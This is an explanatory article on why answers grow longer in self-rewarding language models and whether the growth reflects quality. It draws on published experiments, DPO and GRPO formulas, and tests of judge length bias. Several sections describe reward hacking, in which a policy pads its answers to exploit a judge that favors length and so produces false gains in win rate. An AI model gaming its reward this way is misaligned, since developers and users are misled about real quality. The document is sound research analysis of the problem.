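# Length growth in self-rewarding language models and whether it tracks quality

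## How a language model is trained on its own judgments

A self-rewarding language model supplies part of its own training signal. It writes several answers to a prompt and grades them, and its developers then train it to prefer the answers it graded highest. The new version repeats the cycle. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They wanted to avoid relying on human graders, whose supply and skill limit what a model can learn from them. Answers often get longer from one round to the next, and the scores that other models give them also rise. These trends alone do not show how much of the gain in scores comes from better content and how much from length.

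### Instruction tuning, preference pairs and judges

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a model at this stage may continue with more questions about other capitals. In instruction tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, after which it replies that the capital is Paris.

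Comparing two answers takes less effort than writing a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The pair usually records which answer won, but not by how much or why.

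Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. The reward model then scores answers in place of the people who made the comparisons. In the classic method, it stays frozen while the language model trains against it. This was the second thing Yuan and colleagues wanted to change, because a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the language model.

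A judge is a language model that does the same job in words, following a prompt that explains how to grade. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test for chat models. Under this prompt, the judge compares two answers on qualities that include depth and level of detail, but must not let length influence its verdict. These instructions conflict, because detail takes words. Judges are attractive mostly because they are cheap. By Lambert's figures, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one from a strong model costs less than a cent.

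### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. For instruction tuning they took 3,200 human-written examples from the Open Assistant dataset. They added 1,630 examples of grading, each with a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. An instruction-tuned copy of the model wrote the gradings, and the researchers kept the ones that ranked answers in the same order as human raters had. The resulting model, M1, could both answer prompts and grade answers.

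1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, saw eight example prompts and wrote new ones in the same style. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed model here to save time.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt (N = 4), with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers differed.
3. M1 graded each answer from 0 to 5. Its scores varied from one attempt to the next, so it graded every answer three times and the researchers took the average.
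4. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. If the two averages were equal, the researchers threw the pair away.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method explained below, turned M1 into M2 with the help of 3,964 such pairs.

M2 then took over both jobs, as writer and as judge, and its 6,942 pairs produced M3. The experiment ended there.

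The pairing step can depend on very small differences in score. Suppose the four averages are 4.33, 4, 4 and 3.67. The first answer beats the last because one of its three gradings came out a point higher and one of the last answer's came out a point lower. Such narrow differences were probably common, since the scores tended to cluster. Many answers in Yuan and colleagues' grading examples received a 4, so they had to remove some of the examples with that score. When they trained the model without any grading examples, it gave nearly everything a 4, and the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs. When scores are this close, a slight bias in the judge can determine which answer the policy (the model in its role as writer) learns from.

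The self-rewarding process also relied partly on an outside judge. During DPO, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare that copy's answers with the previous copy's on 253 test prompts. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop training, so any bias toward long answers in Claude 2's judgments could have affected which copy they kept.

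### The judge prompt

The prompt that M1 and M2 used for grading builds the score up one point at a time.

| Point | What earns it | Bearing on length |
|---|---|---|
| First | Relevance, with some information on the request | Allows gaps and irrelevant material |
| Second | Dealing with a substantial part of the question | Rewards coverage |
| Third | Answering the basic elements in a useful way | Rewards coverage |
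| Fourth | A direct, comprehensive, well-organized reply in the manner of an AI assistant | Rewards coverage; forgives slight lapses in conciseness |
| Fifth | A reply tailored to the question, with expert knowledge | Rules out extraneous information |

Taken literally, the scale allows an answer that leaves things out to miss the second, third and fourth points, while an answer that covers everything and then adds padding should miss only the fifth. This does not prove that the scale favors length. If all four answers to a prompt cover the question, the fifth point separates them, and the more concise answer should score higher if the model applies the wording of that point when it grades.

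Yuan and colleagues first tried a prompt from earlier work that described five quality levels and asked the judge to pick one. It ruled out irrelevant information from the fourth level upward, so as written it was stricter about padding than the additive prompt. They dropped it because the instruction-tuned model, acting as judge, agreed with human raters on 26.6% of answer pairs with this prompt, against 65.1% with the additive one. They attribute this to the model's difficulty breaking a multiple-choice question into smaller ones about separate aspects of the answer.

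### From pairs to a new model

DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It minimizes this quantity:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (w for "wins") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for "loses"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the policy before this training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number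 to a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The parameter $\beta$, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how tightly the loss ties the policy to the reference model.

The remaining symbol, $s(y)$, is the change since the start of training in the log-probability that the policy gives answer $y$. It is above 0 if training has made that answer more likely. At the start, $s(y_w)$ and $s(y_l)$ are both 0, so the number inside $\sigma$ is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the difference between $s(y_w)$ and $s(y_l)$ is 5. The number inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, $\sigma$ gives about 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Lambert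 notes that this often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling faster.

The formula omits two things that matter for length. It has no term for the size of the judge's preference, so it treats a pair with average scores of 4.33 and 3.67 the same as a pair with averages of 5 and 1. The loss does give some pairs more weight than others, but that weight depends on the policy's own probabilities and is larger where the policy still favors the rejected answer. The formula also has no term for length, although length still affects the loss through the probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer contributes more terms.

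The loop seems to work because the model learns from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues also tried plain instruction tuning on 11,254 of the model's own answers that had scored a perfect 5, without rejected answers for comparison, and found no setting in which it helped.

Some later versions of the loop replace DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 in that work. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy then scores each answer itself, whereas *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. Scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the tokens of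 above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, with a cap on how much any one update can reinforce and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. GRPO therefore uses every answer in the group, while the pairing step of Yuan and colleagues keeps two of four. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences, since scores of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 also become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative update rule, also mentions an optimization bias in GRPO that can favor longer answers, which would increase length independently of the judge.

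### What "longer" can mean

Take the prompt "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and three possible answers. The first is short and complete:

> Three to four days in a closed container.

The second is long and padded:

Cooked rice generally keeps for three to four days in the fridge, and it keeps best in a closed container.

The third is just as long as the second, 54 words, and more complete:

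Cooked rice keeps for three to four days in a closed container in the fridge, if it went in within two hours of cooking. Rice can carry bacterial spores that survive boiling. If it is left on the counter, they grow and can produce a toxin that reheating does not destroy, so rice left out overnight should be thrown away.

Length growth is any rise in a model's average answer length, whatever its cause or value. A model that gives the eight-word answer before training and either of the 54-word answers after it shows length growth. Verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs, and of these answers only the padded one is verbose.

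A judge has length bias if it tends to score longer answers higher when their content is no better, for example by scoring a padded answer above an eight-word one that says the same thing. Preferring a longer answer that adds a warning is not a sign of bias, because the warning tells the reader more. Length exploitation occurs when the policy learns to write longer answers because length raises its reward. A biased judge is not enough to cause this. If the policy's answers to a given prompt are all about equally long, the bias gives none of them an advantage.

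Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, make the same distinction in more general terms. They use "proxy gap" for the difference between what developers want from an answer and what the reward measures, and "reward hacking" for cases where training moves a policy toward answers that score well at the expense of the real objective. Verbosity is one of their examples of the simplest kind of reward hacking, in which a policy amplifies a surface feature that tends to accompany high scores, because adding the feature is easier than reasoning better. In a self-rewarding loop, the same network is both judge and policy, so the judge's bias and the policy's exploitation of it can develop together.

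Longer answers can be better ones. Lambert points to Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer under preference training in a way that helped the people rating them, and which climbed ten places in Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. But averages alone don't distinguish useful growth from padding. In Yuan and colleagues' training run, answers more than doubled in length while the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model, also doubled. A model could produce that pattern by learning either to write the padded answer or to add the warning about the toxin.

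When length and scores rise together, the central question is therefore what part of the rise in scores would remain if length were held equal. Comparing the two 54-word answers is straightforward, because any difference in score must come from something other than length. It is harder to compare the eight-word answer with the one that includes the warning, because the warning does not fit into eight words, and limiting both answers to that length would remove the improvement along with the extra text.

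## Length and quality in the first self-rewarding experiments

### Llama 2 70B over three rounds

In early 2024 Yuan and colleagues tested M1, the instruction-tuned starting point, and its successors M2 and M3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests, GPT-4 compared each model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10. The researchers also used nine benchmarks with known answers, including GSM8K (school math problems), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). Finally, they tested each model as a judge by counting how often it ranked two answers in the same order as human raters had.

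| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AlpacaEval answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Natural Questions | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
| MMLU | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |
| Judge's agreement with human raters | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

Between M1 and M3, the answers became 2.3 times as long and the win rate doubled, but the win rate did not rise in proportion to length. The first round of DPO added 460 characters and 5.4 points of win rate, and the second added 1,000 characters and 5.1 points. Perhaps GPT-4 gave less credit for each additional paragraph, or perhaps most of the gain had little to do with length; the figures are consistent with both explanations. A length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be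 if the answers were as long as the baseline's, would have helped to distinguish them. Yuan and colleagues did not report one, and AlpacaEval's developers introduced the measure later that year.

An appendix to Yuan and colleagues' paper suggests that many of M3's answers were longer than they needed to be. The researchers had GPT-4 estimate how long a good answer to each AlpacaEval request should be. GPT-4 estimated three sentences or fewer for 63% of the requests, and a paragraph or less for 96%. M3's answers averaged 2,552 characters, or roughly 400 words. GPT-4's estimate is not the same as what a user wants, and M1's answers, at under 200 words, probably exceeded it too. Still, when GPT-4 acted as judge, the win rate rose for requests of every expected length, including those for which GPT-4 had recommended a one-sentence answer.

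The gains also varied by subject. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, the role-play score rose 1.08 points between M1 and M3, while the coding score rose 0.10. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model better use what it already knew. The uneven gains could mean that answers became fuller and better organized, or that extra text impresses a judge most when there is no right answer to check.

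On the benchmarks with known answers, seven of nine scores fell from M1 to M3, MMLU stayed flat and one rose by less than a point. Most of these declines are weak evidence about the quality of the model's writing, because in five of the nine tests the model writes nothing. The researchers take whichever option it rates most probable, so neither padding nor a better explanation can change the score. GSM8K and Natural Questions do require written answers, and the model lost 2.6 points on the first and 3.6 on the second. Both tests score by exact match, which may penalize a model for adding words to a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts had little to do with these tasks, and M3 still scored above the original Llama 2 on both. The results give no sign that the higher win rate came from more knowledge or better math, but it could have come from better coverage,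 clarity or tone.

The judge's growing agreement with human raters is the best evidence in the table that something other than length improved. However, if the raters tended to favor longer answers, a judge could agree with them more often by favoring length more. Yuan and colleagues did not report agreement separately for answers of similar length. Among answers the model scored a perfect 5, the share that humans had ranked first was less steady, rising from 41.5% to 44.3% and then falling to 43.2%.

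### The blind comparison by human readers

Yuan and colleagues also compared each model's answers by hand with those of a baseline, the same Llama 2 model instruction-tuned only on human-written answers. They used 50 prompts drawn at random from a test set of 256. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. The later models beat the baseline by wider margins. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 judged answers to the full set, with M2 beating the baseline on 49.2% of prompts and losing on 14.5%, and M3 winning on 62.5% and losing on 9.8%.

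The human evaluation makes it unlikely that the gains were only an artifact of GPT-4's judgment. But the annotators were the paper's authors, and 50 prompts leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a win rate near 60%. The annotators couldn't see the models' names, but they could see how long the answers were. If people share GPT-4's preference for longer answers, a blind comparison will reproduce it without showing whether the extra text was useful. To test that, the annotators would have needed to compare answers of similar length or mark which parts of the longer ones helped.

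Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that the growth in length "may be a factor in relative performance", and wrote in their limitations section that "there is a known correlation between length and estimated quality". They left open whether reward hacking could happen in the training loop. They also said that using language models both to supply the training scores and to judge some of the results called for a deeper analysis than they had given.

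### Smaller models with a length-controlled win rate

Two papers from 2025 reran the loop on smaller models and reported both the ordinary and length-controlled win rates. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) used two versions of Mistral 7B, a base model that they fine-tuned on about 6,000 example answers and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. They also trained both versions on 2,000 examples of grading, then ran three rounds with Yuan and colleagues' judge prompt. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the values before the first round and after the last.

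| Model | Length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Zhou and colleagues) | 965 → 1,192 | 6.35% → 7.22% | 10.65% → 10.74% | 35.4% → 35.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (Zhou and colleagues) | 1,549 → 2,871 | 16.14% → 28.44% | 23.52% → 24.01% | 49.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | 1,324 → 1,882 | 5.96% → 19.69% | 8.73% → 19.92% | 53.0% → 55.0% |

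For Mistral 7B Instruct, almost the whole gain disappears after controlling for length. In the first round, the ordinary win rate rose by 10 points and the length-controlled rate by 3.2. Over the next two rounds, the answers grew by another 50% and the ordinary rate rose by 2.4 points, but the length-controlled rate fell by 2.7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the loop can produce "a false improvement" through length bias. With 805 prompts, a change of a point or two could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that real progress stopped after the first round than that the answers got worse.

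Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the opposite result. Its answers grew by 42%, and its length-controlled win rate more than doubled. In the last round, its answers grew by only 17 characters on average, but the length-controlled rate rose by 2.4 points. Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. The final model's answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's, and its score rose from 6.3 to 8.8, where the 8.8 has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Length growth cannot explain this gain, though some other bias in GPT-4o could explain part of it.

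The same team ran the loop on four more models. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.96% to 35.57% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 11.45% to 21.53% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.72% to 25.48% for Mistral 7B, but only from 2.99% to 3.37% for Llama 3.2 3B. The Mistral result is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' runs. The two teams used different example answers to prepare their models, different models to grade the examples from which theirs learned to judge (GPT-4o in one case and Llama 3 70B in the other), and different judges for the final evaluation. Any of these differences could matter, and neither team varied them one at a time. The 70B run is the closest in size to the 2024 experiment, and it makes it plausible that part of the original gain would have remained after correcting for length. But it started from a newer model and different data, so it can't show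 how much would have remained.

The two win rates can also diverge when a separate model grades the policy's answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.1 8B run with Auto-J 13B as the judge in every round. In the last round, the ordinary win rate rose from 28.07% to 28.94%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 21.43% to 19.59%. They do not report answer lengths for this run, but longer answers are the most likely cause. Using a separate judge therefore does not reliably prevent length exploitation.

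Scores on tasks with known answers changed little in either paper. Zhou and colleagues' models stayed within about a point of their starting scores on both GSM8K and MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B gained two points on GSM8K and 1.3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It also gained 0.7 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 1.8 on the programming test HumanEval, or three more problems out of 164. These gains are small compared with the doubled win rate.

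Flat scores like these are limited evidence against real improvement. Zhou and colleagues also tested a modified loop, described below, which raised Mistral 7B Instruct's length-controlled win rate by 13 points but left its GSM8K score unchanged. They attribute the unchanged score to a low learning rate and to training prompts that had little in common with the benchmarks. If a model can improve that much on everyday requests while its math score stays flat, then the flat or falling scores in Yuan and colleagues' experiment do not show that their model's longer answers were padding.

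### Why a model's own labels lose value

That explanation does not cover every case. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) drew their training prompts partly from the training sets of the benchmarks they tested on, and still saw scores fall. The five benchmarks were two sets of ARC science questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science), SIQA (everyday social situations) and GSM8K. In their main version of the loop, the model's score for an answer is $s(y)$, the quantity from the DPO formula that measures how much more likely training has made that answer compared with the original model, rather than a grade written in words. They chose this score because they found that models of about 7 billion parameters judged poorly when prompted to grade answers.

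| Llama 3 in the *CREAM* experiments | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over five benchmarks, plain loop | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| Average over five benchmarks, modified loop | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |
| GSM8K, plain loop | 78.39% | 78.01% | 77.48% | 75.83% | 64.22% | 59.29% |

The weaker Llama 2 declined sooner, from an average of 49.35% at M1 to 40.08% at M3. A 13-billion-parameter version did no better, and its GSM8K score dropped from 36.09% to 20.77%. When Wang, He and colleagues used a judge prompt with Llama 3, as in the original method, the average fell to 77.62% in the first round of DPO and 77.17% in the second, although GSM8K rose slightly to 78.99%. The paper reports no answer lengths, so these results show that the loop can damage a model but not whether length growth contributed.

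A control run suggests that the labels caused the decline. Wang, He and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of an external reward model, which was helped by the benchmarks' correct answers, and otherwise ran the same kind of training. Llama 2's average rose to 59.35% at M3 instead of falling. So the model could learn from its own answers as long as something else judged them.

They attribute this to the loop forcing a choice between answers that are about equally good. DPO then treats that choice as certain, and the next model, trained on the mistake, repeats it when labeling new pairs. To measure how arbitrary the choices were, they had successive models rank the same five answers to each prompt. Five answers make ten pairs, and the later model ordered only 39% of pairs the same way as the earlier one in the first comparison and 46% in the second, compared with the 50%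 expected from random rankings.

The *CREAM* method uses this disagreement to soften the labels. If two successive models agree on 75% of pairs, the training loss gives a weight of 0.75 to each pair as labeled and 0.25 to the same pair with chosen and rejected swapped. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart even when the policy is nearly certain. With the mixed loss, the push stops once the policy favors the chosen answer with probability 0.75. The modified loop's better results in the table support the idea that overconfident labels caused much of the harm.

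Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared the preferences Mistral 7B expressed as a judge with those implied by its own $s(y)$, this time with the base model as reference. The two disagreed on between 48% and 52% of pairs in every round, about what chance would produce. On RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known winners, Mistral 7B picked the better answer about 50% of the time and the Instruct version about 60%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that judging fails to improve because nothing in the loop trains it directly. A judge this weak could still push length in a consistent direction, since errors about content may cancel out across thousands of pairs while a steady preference for longer answers would not.

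Their remedy is to train the two signals to agree, use only the pairs on which they do, and subtract a length penalty from the judge's preference. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate reached 24.92% for Mistral 7B and 35.02% for the Instruct version, compared with 10.74% and 24.01% in the plain loop. The penalty seems to have removed text that did little for quality. Without it in Mistral 7B's last round, answers averaged 2,083 characters instead of 1,941, the ordinary win rate was almost the same, and the length-controlled rate was 1.5 points lower. In the Instruct run, answers shortened from 2,122 to 2,004 characters in the round that introduced the penalty, while the length-controlled rate rose by six points.

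Wang, Wang and colleagues locate the problem in the pairs themselves. As the policy improves, so do its worst answers, and the chosen and rejected ones come to resemble each other. GPT-4o-mini, a model outside the loop, scored both sides of the pairs, and over four rounds the gap between them shrank to a ninth of its original size. The effect on training follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the model's weights:

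$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad \hat r = \beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]
$$

The first term in the square brackets is the change that would make the chosen answer more likely, and the second is the change that would make the rejected one more likely. If the answers are nearly alike, the two changes are too, so subtracting one from the other leaves little. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. The constant depends on the pair, so the proof alone does not establish how fast learning slows down. The plain loop was still gaining on AlpacaEval in its fourth round, so their description of the outcome as a collapse of training overstates their results.

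To keep the chosen and rejected answers apart, they take rejected answers from the original model whenever its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. They also train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and use its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher. After two rounds, which took about as much computation as four rounds of the plain loop, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, against 19.92% for the plain loop, and a GSM8K score of 56.3%, against 55.0%. Its answers were also longer, at 2,063 characters against 1,882. The design may contribute to this because the original model wrote the shortest answers of all, so using them as rejected answers can teach the policy to favor length along with whatever else has improved. With Auto-J 13B as judge, the second round of this method raised the ordinary win rate from 31.30% to 35.40% but cut the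 length-controlled rate from 26.61% to 19.87%.

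## Why a judge model scores longer answers higher

A judge model's preference for long answers can come from the human choices in its training data or from a prompt that rewards coverage. Longer answers tend to be more complete, so the preference is often correct. But when the extra text is only repetition, the judge may still score the answer higher. Length bias is hard to measure mainly because it is hard to separate the justified part of this preference from the rest.

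### Preference data in which longer answers win

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer answer was chosen in three sets of preference pairs. The share was 55.7% in WebGPT, where human raters compared answers to open-ended questions; 59.6% in Stack, where users' votes on a technical question-and-answer site decided the winner; and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues. The RLCD figure is weak evidence about human taste, because a model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected one.

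Reward models trained on these pairs turned a mild imbalance into a strong one. Singhal and colleagues took eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. When they tracked individual pairs during training, the reward models' predictions for most pairs stayed low-confidence, and the high-confidence predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length seems to be one of the few patterns in such data that a reward model learns easily.

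To test whether the imbalance caused the correlation, they removed pairs until longer answers won and lost equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62, so the imbalance cannot be the only cause.

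Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern in a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They treat length as a confounder, a factor tied to both the content of an answer and the raters' choice. A reward model that relies on length can then do well on held-out pairs from the same source, and the error appears only when a policy writes text unlike those pairs.

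A model that judges its own answers can also inherit a preference for longer ones from human raters. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to filter their grading examples. If the raters favored longer answers, gradings that also favored them were more likely to pass the filter.

### What early reward models taught their policies

Singhal and colleagues then trained Llama 7B models against their reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose at the time. Both answer length and reward rose. To estimate how much of the reward gain came from something other than length, they sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bucket:

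$$
\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\bar R_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar R_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)
$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar R_b$ is the average reward in the bucket. If a policy's answers only shift from short buckets to long ones, its total reward rises but its non-length gain is zero.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
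|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Length therefore accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD and a little under half on Stack. Singhal and colleagues point out that the Stack answers started close to the length limit, which left less room for growth. The 2% non-length share for WebGPT is uncertain because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. In a second run, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer together, and the non-length share was 15.1% of a much smaller total gain.

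Their next experiment removed the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone:

$$
R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|
$$

The reward peaks when an answer reaches a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer earns 0.5 and a 156-token answer earns 1. Singhal and colleagues compared the resulting policies with the starting model on 500 prompts per setting. OpenAI models, prompted to imitate human raters, judged the answers. For another comparison, the researchers had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest.

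| Win rate against the starting model (average length in tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement that the learned reward models had produced. This suggests that those reward models did little more than encourage longer answers, at least as measured by these judges. But the judges did not always prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers were longer than those from length-only training, yet they did worse. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, answers grew longer, but the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.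 They suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Some of the gain from a length reward can therefore reflect better answers, but the experiment does not show how much.

### Padding and truncation tests

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated length from content more directly by changing one while holding the other roughly constant, and tested five judges this way. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178 words that elaborated without adding new facts. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a judge that picks the longer answer 70% of the time and the shorter one 30% of the time gets +0.40. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 complete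 answers from an average of 485 words to 182 and recorded how often the judge preferred the complete version.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Padding score, reasoning plus rubric | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
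| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The truncation results show why a preference for longer answers is often right. Cutting an answer removes content, and every judge usually preferred the full version. This test cannot detect length bias by itself, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%. With the plain prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favored longer answers even when the extra text added no facts. Claude slightly favored the shorter version in those cases, but it chose the longer answer every time it was more complete, so it was not just favoring brevity.

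With 50 pairs, chance alone can move a score by as much as 0.28 in either direction, though by less if the judge often declares a tie. The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore fairly secure, but Claude's true score could easily be zero rather than the measured −0.12. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, but they do not test a preference for padding. Some readers may find an elaboration useful even if it contains no new facts. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

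### Prompts that reward coverage

The middle columns of the table show the results when Soumik asked for more careful grading. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's padding score by 0.30 and Claude's by 0.18. The other prompt also had the judge score each answer on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A longer answer can more easily appear complete and deep, and none of the five criteria explicitly rewards brevity.

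Adding these criteria to step-by-step reasoning raised the padding score of four judges by 0.02 to 0.10 and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.08. Changes of this size are weak evidence with so few pairs. The setup with the rubric also showed each pair in both orders and declared a tie if the two verdicts disagreed, which could have hidden some of the rubric's effect. It is therefore plausible that coverage criteria increase length bias, but the evidence is weaker than it is for step-by-step reasoning. Soumik also did not test a prompt that rules out extraneous information, as Yuan and colleagues' prompt does.

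More careful grading also improved agreement with human raters. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Llama's from 65.0% to 69.5%, though both became more favorable to padding. A judge can therefore agree more with people even as its length bias gets worse. This weakens the evidence from the Llama 2 experiment, where the judge's agreement with human raters also grew.

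### Redundancy that a judge fails to notice

A judge may also favor padding because it does not detect that a passage repeats earlier content. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers with a verifiable winner, had a separate model make the rejected answer wordier, and measured how consistent Qwen3 4B's verdicts remained. Consistency averaged 73.9% when Qwen3 4B answered at once and 83.5% when it reasoned first. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the figures were 59.5% and 71.9%.

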